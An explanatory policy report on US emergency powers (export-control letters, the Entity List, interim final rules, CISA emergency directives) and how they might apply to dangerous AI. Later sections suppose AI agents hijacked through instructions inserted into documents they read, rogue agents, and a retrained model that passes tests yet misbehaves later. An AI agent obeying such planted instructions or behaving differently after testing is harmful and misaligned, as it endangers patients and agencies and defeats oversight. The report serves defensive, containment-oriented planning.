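In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing performance. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy to consider such sales case by case if the exporter met conditions such as independent testing in the United States, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*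 (2026) describes House records of approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

BIS also sent letters in May 2025 to the three leading suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, barring them from selling certain software to customers in China without a license. Chinese companies could keep using programs they had already installed but could not get updates or support. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called the letters novel because earlier ones had usually named particular customers, while these treated all of China as a risk. But the 2022 letter to Nvidia had already covered two whole countries, so the letters were novel mainly because they extended this approach to another industry.

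BIS withdrew the design-software letters on July 2, less than a month after China agreed to ease its own limits on critical minerals, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). BIS also lifted restrictions on Enterprise Products, a pipeline company that exports ethane. Enterprise attached its withdrawal letter to a securities filing, making public a kind of letter that outsiders rarely see.

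| Company and product | Letter or notice | What happened next | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, A100 and H100 chips | August 26, 2022 | BIS announces a general rule | 42 |
| Nvidia, H20 chip | April 9, 2025 | Nvidia announces that officials will grant licenses | 96 |
| Cadence, design software | May 23, 2025 | BIS withdraws the letter | 40 |
| Synopsys, design software | May 29, 2025 | BIS withdraws the letter | 34 |

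The 2025 restrictions ended or eased because the government changed its mind, without court involvement. BIS had justified the design-software letters by the risk of military use in China, which a minerals deal did not reduce. An is-informed letter has no expiry date, but in practice it lasts only as long as the government wants it to, and trade talks can quickly change what the government wants.

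In April 2026, BIS again used letters to order several equipment makers to halt certain shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The recipients were believed to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the move but argued that it would work only if it also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Hua Hong might also be able to buy substitutes from foreign or Chinese suppliers. BIS turned its 2022 letters into regulations, but Reuters noted that the Trump administration has used letters fairly often without always doing so. Without a regulation, competitors that received no letter can remain unrestricted indefinitely.

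### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals, and restricts everyone who sells to them. BIS first published it in February 1997.

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. To list an organization, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep an organization on the list unless more senior officials or the president overrule it. The committee does not have to warn an organization or hear its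 side before listing it.

A listing takes effect through a notice in the Federal Register, usually on the day of publication, though BIS often lets goods already in transit arrive. From then on, suppliers need a license to send the listed organization the items covered by its entry. Most entries cover every item under the export regulations, including ordinary goods that aren't on any control list. The requirement also applies to sales inside the buyer's own country. According to Kharon, the Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German engineering company, "did not appreciate" that it needed a license for goods that distributors within China supplied to SMIC. Mondaq (2026) reports that BIS reached a settlement with Exyte in 2026.

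A listing is milder than a Treasury sanction because Americans may still buy from a listed company, invest in it and hold its money. Against a foreign group running a stolen model, a listing would help mainly by cutting off future supplies of chips and software.

### Subsidiaries and the affiliates rule

For most of the list's history, BIS applied it only to the legal entities it named. A listed company could therefore keep buying through a separately incorporated subsidiary, as long as the subsidiary did not pass the goods on to its parent. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur Group in March 2023, but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Registering a new company is quick, but the committee has to identify and vote on each one.

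In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. The Treasury already applied a similar test to its sanctions, but exporters suddenly had to trace the ownership of longtime customers.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. After a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension from November 9, 2026 until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links this extension to the truce as well. The rule will take effect again when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. As of December 5, 2026, an unlisted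 subsidiary of a listed company can generally buy American goods that don't require a license for another reason.

### The dispute over chips for Chinese firms abroad

Special rules for advanced chips partly fill this gap. Since November 2023 BIS has required a license to sell them to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in another country, such as Malaysia. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the Biden administration, moved this requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section of the regulations. Four months later BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left some exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

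The confusion grew in May 2026. According to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), the Government Accountability Office decided on May 12 that the press release was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. An anonymous paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" was circulating in Washington. On May 31, BIS issued guidance confirming that the requirement had been in force all along.

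Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. They had the better legal argument, because in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had kept a presumption of denying licenses for Chinese-owned firms abroad, which would make no sense if those firms needed no license. But an exporter who checked only the section that used to contain the requirement would have found just the less powerful chips listed.

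In practice, sellers' beliefs matter most, but there is little evidence of what they were. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, cites a Reuters source in the chip supply chain who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips were sold through the gap, though no official count has confirmed this. BIS let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, noted that the guidance also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

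Nvidia said that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it of the requirement by letter. AMD did not respond to questions. Nvidia's letter did not bind AMD or the distributors and server makers that resell Nvidia's chips, and they could not have consulted it to learn how BIS read its own rules. If large numbers of chips did reach Chinese-owned firms without licenses, the most likely route was through sellers that had received no letter.

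BIS can draft a letter in hours, but it still has to decide to send it and know which companies to send it to. The Taiwanese outlet TechNews (2026) reported that former officials told Politico in July 2026 that delays and inaction at BIS could let thousands of advanced chips reach Beijing. The White House replied that the anonymous complaints only proved the official in charge was effective. BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier license requirements in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

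### Challenging a letter or a listing

The export statute exempts BIS from notice-and-comment requirements and from the usual grounds for suing an agency, so a company generally cannot challenge a BIS decision in court for ignoring evidence or being unreasonable. It can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statutory powers.

Those arguments seldom succeed. In July 2020 BIS listed Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. Esquel sued, arguing that the statute did not allow listings over human rights. In July 2022 a federal appeals court refused to block the listing because the company could not show the clear violation its claim required. Foreign companies with little presence in the United States may also be unable to claim constitutional rights there.

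The secrecy of the record makes a challenge even harder. A Federal Register notice usually explains a listing briefly, but the committee's evidence stays unpublished and may be classified. An is-informed letter may contain little more than BIS's conclusion that a risk exists. The recipient also has a commercial reason not to sue, since it will need licenses from BIS. No court is known to have struck down an is-informed letter.

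If BIS tried to stop an AI developer from publishing a model, the developer would have a better chance in court than a chipmaker would. The Institute for Law & AI notes that in the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as unconstitutional prior restraints (bans on speech before it happens). The government could reply, as it might under IEEPA, that model weights are more like a machine than a book. BIS has mostly avoided the question so far because it exempts published software.

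### What happens inside the United States

Training a model in the United States and running it for users there is not an export, so neither a letter nor a listing can stop it. BIS could forbid a developer from sending unpublished weights to a data center abroad. It could also restrict what the developer shares with its foreign staff, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. At an AI company with many foreign researchers, this could seriously slow the work, though American employees could continue.

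Foreign customers who use a model over the internet are harder to reach with export controls, because they receive its answers but never a copy of the weights. BIS has long held that giving someone remote use of software is generally not an export of the software. But under another part of the regulations, "US persons", which include companies, may not "support" foreign work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons without a license. The Institute for Law & AI points out that support covers almost any service the provider knows may help such work. BIS can send is-informed letters under this provision too, so it could tell a developer that serving certain foreign customers carried an unacceptable risk of helping them make biological weapons.

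A broad ban on foreign users can also affect Americans, because a developer that cannot reliably tell the two apart has to shut out both. That is probably why the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models ended all public access. But if a developer lost control of a model that it used only for its own research, with American staff and computers, BIS would have no export to stop.

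## Interim final rules and the good-cause exception

An is-informed letter binds one company, but an agency can bind a whole industry just as fast by publishing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency seeks public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act does not mention such rules. An agency can issue one only if an exception excuses it from publishing a proposal first, and its choice of exception strongly affects how the rule fares in court.

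### Four ways around notice and comment

| Exception | What the agency can skip | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Good cause | The proposal and the comment period | That these steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest |
| Good cause for immediate effect | The 30-day wait before a rule takes effect | That the need for haste outweighs the time companies need to prepare |
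| Military and foreign affairs | The proposal, the comments and the wait | That the rule involves a military or foreign affairs function |
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | All of the above, and most court review | That the rule falls under the export statute |

An agency that relies on good cause must publish its finding and brief reasons in the rule. Notice and comment is impracticable when the danger would arrive before the agency could finish the procedure, as with a defect that could cause aircraft to crash. It is unnecessary for trivial corrections. It is contrary to the public interest when announcing the rule in advance would cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The usual example is a price freeze, because sellers would raise their prices before it began. A ban on publishing certain model weights might also qualify, because developers could publish them during a 60-day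 comment period.

The 30-day wait before a rule takes effect has its own good-cause exception, with a looser test. An agency can therefore take comments as usual and still put the final rule into force immediately. The longer wait for major rules also has a good-cause exception.

The military and foreign affairs exception requires no finding of urgency, but judges read it narrowly because so many rules affect other countries in some way. In July 2019 the Trump administration issued an interim rule denying asylum to most migrants who had crossed another country without seeking protection there. The administration argued that the rule would help its talks with Mexico and Central American governments, and that advance notice would set off a rush to the border. A federal judge in Washington threw the rule out in June 2020. He held that a rule must clearly and directly involve foreign affairs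 to qualify for the exception, and he found too little evidence that a rush would follow. Under that test, limits on selling chips to foreign buyers would probably qualify, but a safety rule for California developers that was justified by competition with China probably would not.

Congress has also exempted whole programs from the Administrative Procedure Act. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts BIS's export regulations from the Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. The same exemption makes BIS's letters and listings hard to challenge. The Defense Production Act's exemption is weaker because it still requires a comment period.

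The export exemption lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue a final rule without first issuing an interim one. In January 2026, BIS published its new policy on chip sales to China as a final rule that took effect the same day, with no comment period before or after. Because the law required no proposal, BIS also did not have to analyze the rule's effect on small businesses.

Two checks still apply to export rules. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, §4821* requires the president to give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons. BIS also sends significant rules to the White House for review. The White House regulatory office received a BIS interim rule on critical technologies on June 4, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The rule had been on the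 government's published agenda since at least spring 2025.

### How judges review a good-cause finding

Courts generally treat good cause as a narrow exception and look for evidence in the reasons the agency published with the rule. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the Federal Communications Commission's interim rules on captioned telephones for people with hearing loss. The Commission had said the fund paying for the service was about to run out of money. The court did not defer to the Commission on this point and found almost nothing in the record to show when the money would run out. Some other appeals courts give agencies more leeway.

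An agency's own delay is often the best evidence against its claim of good cause. An agency that spent six months writing a rule could have used two of them to take comments. In October 2020 the Labor and Homeland Security Departments issued interim rules that tightened visas for skilled foreign workers, citing unemployment caused by the pandemic. A federal judge in California set the rules aside on December 1, 54 days after publication. He accepted that the pandemic was beyond the government's control, but reasoned that the government could have responded sooner because unemployment had jumped in the spring.

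An agency can sometimes rely on the good-cause exception even after a delay. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that let the government take licenses from pilots it considered security threats, although officials had issued the rule without public comment 16 months after the September 11 attacks. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency could take two months to draft a vaccine rule and still claim good cause. In both cases the danger was continuing, and the agencies could explain how they had used the time.

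The government's earlier statements could undermine its claim of good cause for an AI rule. If officials had spent a year warning in speeches that models could break into hospitals, a company challenging the rule would quote those speeches to show that the government had had time to ask for comments.

### How often agencies skip the proposal

In the best-known count, *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that agencies published no proposal for about 35 percent of the 568 major rules they issued from 2003 through 2010. That is about 200 rules, or one every two weeks. For the roughly 30,000 smaller rules, many of them routine, the share was 44 percent. These figures cover every exception, including exemptions for whole programs, not only good cause.

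The count ends in 2010, before the pandemic brought a wave of interim health and labor rules. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to use the good-cause exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. The share of rules issued without a proposal could easily be different today, but agencies already skipped that step often in ordinary times.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a worldwide system of chip controls into effect as an interim final rule. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, filled 41 pages of the Federal Register.

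The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), sales to the first tier needed no license, and BIS would presume approval for the second and denial for the third, which included China. The law firm adds that the rule was meant to limit China's use of computing power in offshore data centers. The rule also created an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

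The rule was in force from January but gave companies time to adjust. Its general compliance date was May 15, the day comments closed, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's docket record (2025) lists 67 comments. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

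That announcement did not repeal anything. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which led to the confusion over licenses for Chinese-owned firms abroad. BIS already had a rescission on its spring 2025 agenda, and the export statute would have let it publish one without seeking public comments, so the delay was due to policy or priorities rather than required procedure.

BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, 675 days after it took effect and 555 days after the announcement. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a provision that applies American controls to certain foreign-made chips. It removed the control on model weights. To stop a developer from sending unpublished weights abroad, officials would now need another legal basis, such as an is-informed letter about a dangerous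 use.

### The remote-access rule

The same document that ended the Diffusion Rule created a new control on renting chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the 132-page rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect on publication three days later. Commerce cited the 2018 export statute as its authority to skip prior public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

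BIS had long taken the opposite position on rented computing power. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the export regulations. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent access to one in Malaysia.

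The new rule leaves most of that interpretation in place and controls the hardware instead. A company needs a license to ship advanced chips to an overseas data center when both of these conditions hold:

- It knows that the data center will supply computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran.
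- The computing power supplied to such companies is "significant", meaning more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance.

That unit is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Even at their theoretical peak, they would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a model. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's chips across several sites, because BIS adds together data centers that are networked to work as one.

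A data center that buys chips for permitted customers needs a license if it later begins renting a significant volume of them to Chinese companies. BIS decides applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

Data centers that were already serving such customers before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. A company that disagrees with those statements can submit a comment, but the export statute leaves it little chance of challenging them in court.

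The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so the department could react quickly if smugglers changed their route.

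The new control does not cover data centers in the United States, because installing a chip in Virginia is not an export. A Chinese company could still rent computing power in those data centers from an American provider. The dormant proposal on cloud customers would have required providers to identify such customers.

### Three days of procedure, three years of discussion

| Step | Date | Days before or after filing |
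|---|---|---|
| BIS asks for comments on remote access in an interim chip rule | October 25, 2023 | 1,118 before |
| BIS proposes identity checks for cloud customers | January 29, 2024 | 1,022 before |
| The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect | January 13, 2025 | 672 before |
| BIS announces that it will replace the Diffusion Rule | May 13, 2025 | 552 before |
| BIS files the remote-access rule | November 16, 2026 | 0 |
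| The rule takes effect | November 19, 2026 | 3 after |
| Comments close | January 19, 2027 | 64 after |
| Existing data centers need a license | February 17, 2027 | 93 after |

In the first of these documents, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security sought views on foreign customers who develop AI models on rented machines. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it.

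A scandal seems to have determined the rule's timing. In the week before the filing, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce replied that it had opened an investigation of the company in 2024. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

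The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), may reflect the same dispute. It describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations.

The government imposed a binding rule on the industry about a week or two after the scandal, but officials could hardly have written 132 pages of technical definitions in that time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as nearly finished four days before the filing. The export exemption shortens only the last stage of rulemaking. In a new kind of crisis, with no draft on file, BIS would need weeks or months to define what it was controlling. It would probably send letters to the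 main companies in the meantime, as it did to Nvidia in 2022.

### A domestic AI rule without an exemption

The remote-access rule would have been much harder to defend if BIS had needed good cause. Officials had asked for comments on the problem three years earlier and started investigating Megaspeed two years earlier. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar praised the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". A judge reviewing a claim of sudden urgency would have cited that statement. The government would probably have relied on the foreign affairs exception instead.

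An agency regulating Americans at home usually has no such alternative. Suppose attackers take over an AI scheduling agent that thousands of hospitals use and begin changing patients' drug orders. The health department, which sets safety conditions for hospitals that treat Medicare patients, wants them to disconnect the agent within ten days. It could take these steps:

1. Officials collect evidence, such as the number of hospitals affected, the injuries so far and the speed at which the attack is spreading.
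2. They write the rule narrowly, to cover this agent and others with the same flaw, and set an end date.
3. They explain in the rule why even a 15-day comment period would leave patients in danger, and separately why hospitals can't have the usual 30 days to prepare.
4. The White House reviews the draft, the Federal Register publishes it, and the department takes comments while it is in force.

With a template ready, the department might do this in one or two weeks, and the rule would have a good chance in court. Its chances would fall if the software's maker had reported the flaw to the department the previous autumn. They would fall further if officials used the attack to impose annual testing on every AI tool in every hospital, because the attack would not make it impracticable to take comments on annual tests.

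Good cause also excuses an agency only from procedural requirements. The department can issue this rule because Congress has already given it power over hospital safety. An agency without comparable power over AI developers could not use an interim rule to order them all to pause, however strong its evidence of an emergency.

### After an interim rule takes effect

The Administrative Procedure Act sets no deadline for replacing an interim rule with a final one, though Congress has set one for some programs. The health department generally has three years to finalize an interim Medicare rule, unless it publishes a notice continuing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no such limit, so exporters can spend years complying with interim rules. BIS issued its first broad chip controls as an interim rule in October 2022, followed them with two more interim rules a year later,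 and then revised those two with another interim rule. In January 2025, it issued an interim rule that amended one from the previous month.

Agencies do not always answer the comments they invite. The Regulatory Review's *GAO Calls on Agencies to Respond to All Comments* describes an agency that received 4,627 comments and never officially responded to any. GAO wanted the White House budget office to encourage replies on all major rules, but the office preferred to decide case by case. Companies that want BIS to raise its 12,000,000 threshold have until January 19 to comment, but BIS may not respond.

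An agency that reads the comments and issues a final rule can greatly strengthen its position. In 2020 the Supreme Court considered rules that let employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their health plans. The government had issued them as interim rules in 2017 and as final rules in 2018. Opponents argued that it had never published a proper proposal, but the Court held that the interim rules had given the public all the notice the law required. An agency that issues an interim AI rule on weak grounds therefore has a reason to finalize it before a court rules on a challenge.

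A court can also strike down an interim rule, sometimes years after it takes effect. In April 2008 the Department of Homeland Security used the good-cause exception to let foreign science and engineering graduates work in the country for an extra 17 months. An early lawsuit failed because the programmers who brought it could not show that the rule had injured them. In August 2015 another judge found that the department had lacked good cause, but left the rule in place for six months, later extended, so that the department could replace it. The replacement went through notice and comment and took effect in May 2016, eight years after the interim rule.

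## Cybersecurity emergency directives to federal agencies

Through an emergency directive, CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, can make every federal civilian agency disconnect a product overnight. Because the directive applies to the government's own computers, the department does not have to show a lawful reason for skipping public comment, as an agency must when it issues a rule for private companies. An administration would probably use this power first if a hostile or hijacked AI system were operating inside federal networks.

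### The power and its limits

Congress created emergency directives in December 2015. Under *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue one in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that substantially threatens an agency's information security. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, can therefore act before a break-in. In August 2025 it issued a directive about a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software, although it knew of no hacker using the flaw at the time.

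The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" in operating an information system, including one that a contractor runs for the agency. Another law delegates this power to the director of CISA, who can issue a directive alone. The director must give reasons, state how long the directive will last, and use the least intrusive means that will work. If a directive would be too slow, the Secretary can personally authorize CISA to use its intrusion-prevention tools on another agency's networks, after notifying that agency.

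CISA's emergency directives do not cover classified or other national security systems. The statute also exempts military and intelligence systems whose compromise would be "debilitating", and CISA treats all systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as exempt. States, cities and private companies do not have to comply. When CISA ordered federal agencies to patch Cisco networking equipment in February 2026, WaterISAC could only urge water utilities to follow the same steps (*CISA Sends Emergency Directive to Mitigate Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

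### Binding operational directives and the catalog

CISA also issues binding operational directives, which set longer-term security requirements under a law passed in 2014. A "risk" is enough to justify one. A February 2026 directive gave agencies 12 to 18 months to replace firewalls, routers and similar devices that manufacturers no longer support, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). Binding operational directives must follow the policies of the White House budget office (OMB), which can revise or repeal the directives.

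A binding directive of November 2021 created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list of software flaws that hackers are already using. CISA sets a date by which civilian agencies must fix each flaw. These deadlines can be as short as those in an emergency directive. On Tuesday, October 27, 2026, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that agencies had until Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June CISA had also told agencies to set patching priorities by real-world risk instead of standard severity scores.

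Unlike a catalog entry, an emergency directive does not require an identified flaw in a particular product. This matters for AI because there may be no patch to install if attackers hijack an AI agent by inserting instructions into the documents it reads.

### SolarWinds hour by hour

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many agencies used to manage their networks. Customers began installing the tampered versions that spring.

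| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday, December 12, 2020 | The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, tells SolarWinds about the malicious code. |
| Sunday afternoon | Reuters reports that hackers have breached the Treasury and Commerce Departments. |
| Sunday evening | FireEye publishes its technical findings. |
| Late Sunday | CISA issues Emergency Directive 21-01. |
| Monday, noon | Agencies' reports are due. |
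| December 18 | CISA shortens the list of affected versions. |
| January 6, 2021 | CISA sets conditions for using Orion again and asks for two more reports, on January 19 and 25. |
| April 22 | CISA orders agencies that the hackers had penetrated more deeply to evict them by July 16. |

CISA's *ED 21-01* required agencies to disconnect or power down Orion immediately, and each department's chief information officer had to attest by noon on Monday that it had done so. Defense One (2020) described noon as the deadline for disconnecting, which is less strict than the directive. Before disconnecting Orion or powering it down, agencies with the necessary skills had to copy the memory of the affected machines, because switching a computer off destroys evidence. CISA also barred agencies from reinstalling Orion, even with a patch, until it gave permission.

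The order was broader than it needed to be, since CISA concluded five days later that some of the versions it covered were clean. Accepting that excess in order to act within hours was reasonable, because CISA knew of no other way to protect the networks at the time.

Disconnecting Orion did not remove the hackers. CISA had evidence that they had also entered networks by other routes, and they could have created accounts that still worked after Orion was gone. The last deadline for evicting them came 215 days after the directive. CISA did not formally close the directive until January 2026, when it retired ten old directives at once.

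### Later directives

| Directive | Threat became public | Directive issued | First main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software | December 9, 2021 | December 17, 2021 | December 23: patch or remove |
| Emails stolen from Microsoft | January 19, 2024 | April 2, 2024 | April 30: reset exposed passwords and keys |
| Cisco firewalls | September 25, 2025 | September 25, 2025 | September 26: check for intruders and update |
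| Cisco networking systems | February 25, 2026 | February 25, 2026 | February 26: submit an inventory |

CISA had added the Log4j flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on December 10, with a due date of December 24, which reduced the danger of waiting eight days to issue an emergency directive. The directive moved the deadline up by a day and required agencies to search for affected software.

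The Microsoft case took 74 days because officials first had to learn what the hackers had taken. Russian intelligence had stolen correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies, some of it containing login details. CISA kept the directive private for nine days before publishing it.

According to MeriTalk (2026), CISA's February 2026 directive gave agencies until 11:59 p.m. the next day to list their affected Cisco systems and until 5 p.m. the day after that to install updates. Two weeks later, CISA (2026) ordered agencies to take further steps, including sending it logs from the affected systems.

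### How well agencies comply

CISA does not routinely publish agency-by-agency results for emergency directives, so outsiders can judge compliance only from incidents and audits.

One cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw. Even so, in February 2022, about two months after the deadline, Iranian government hackers used the flaw to enter a federal agency's network through an unpatched server. CISA spotted signs of the intrusion only in April. After the 2025 Cisco directive, CISA found that agencies had reported devices as patched that were still running vulnerable versions, so an official's signed report is weak evidence unless CISA can check it.

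The best compliance figures are for a December 2024 binding directive that gave agencies until June 2025 to adopt safer settings in their cloud software. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline and 78 still had not complied in February 2026. The department's inspector general counted an agency as failing unless it had adopted every mandatory setting, so the totals probably include some agencies that had nearly complied. But the missing settings included basic ones, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

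The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. The law requires agencies to obey but gives CISA no way to penalize those that don't. The same statute lets OMB hold agencies accountable through their technology budgets, but a budget cut months later is little use in an emergency.

Agencies also have an incomplete view of their own systems. CISA runs a program that monitors federal networks and feeds the results into shared dashboards. In GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), officials at 21 of 23 agencies said they had not fully implemented the program's tools for network security and data protection. Seven agencies had trouble with inaccurate data, which staff had to correct by hand. GAO's recommendations on both problems were still open in May 2026.

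### A directive for a compromised AI agent

Suppose attackers tamper with an AI agent that dozens of agencies use to sort email and draft replies. CISA could adapt the SolarWinds directive like this:

1. List every instance of the agent, including copies inside other products, along with the data and accounts each one can reach.
2. Revoke its credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and access tokens it uses, and any others it could have read.
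3. Disconnect it and block traffic to and from the servers that run it.
4. Keep the logs of its instructions, outputs and actions. The SolarWinds follow-up required 180 days of logs from agencies that went on using Orion.
5. Report within 24 hours, with the chief information officer attesting to each step.

Revoking the AI agent's credentials should come before disconnection because the agent may run on the vendor's computers. The agency cannot shut it down there, but it does control what the agent can log in to. Staff would then have to look for what the agent left behind, such as new accounts or altered files, as they did after SolarWinds.

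Agencies would find it harder to know when they could switch the agent back on. Before CISA let agencies use Orion again, the National Security Agency examined the new version and verified that the malicious code was gone. Nobody can verify a retrained model that way, because a model that passes its tests could still misbehave later. CISA would probably have to let agencies restore the agent in stages, with few permissions at first.

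The statute also limits CISA to addressing AI dangers that threaten agencies' information security, such as a model that breaks into computers or an agent that leaks agency files. CISA could not use an emergency directive against a public chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the chatbot does not threaten that security.

In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the standards agency NIST published ten practices for handling rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). Civilian agencies could already use this voluntary guidance as a starting point, and CISA could make the practices compulsory for them through a binding directive before an emergency.

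### Missing inventories and vendor-hosted models

The first step in that directive would be the hardest. Agencies publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI, but these describe purposes, such as screening benefit claims, and do not list running agents with their permissions and locations. An agency may also have bought ordinary office software without knowing which company's model powers its new assistant. A directive that named only the model would miss copies of it in such software.

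When a vendor hosts an agency's system, CISA has to work through the agency. After SolarWinds, it told each agency to contact its own service providers, so many agencies could be asking the same provider the same questions. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use, now shortens this process. It emailed its *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) to every provider in its marketplace on the evening that CISA issued its February 2026 directive. Providers had about 47 hours to update affected systems, tell their federal customers what they had done and report back.

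That route covers only the part of a provider's service that FedRAMP has approved. If a developer hosted a dangerous model, CISA could cut off the government's access, but the developer could keep selling the model to everyone else. Contracts could give agencies more control, for example by requiring a developer to save logs or freeze a model version on request. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the June 2026 patching directive does not apply to contractors, but that agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems.

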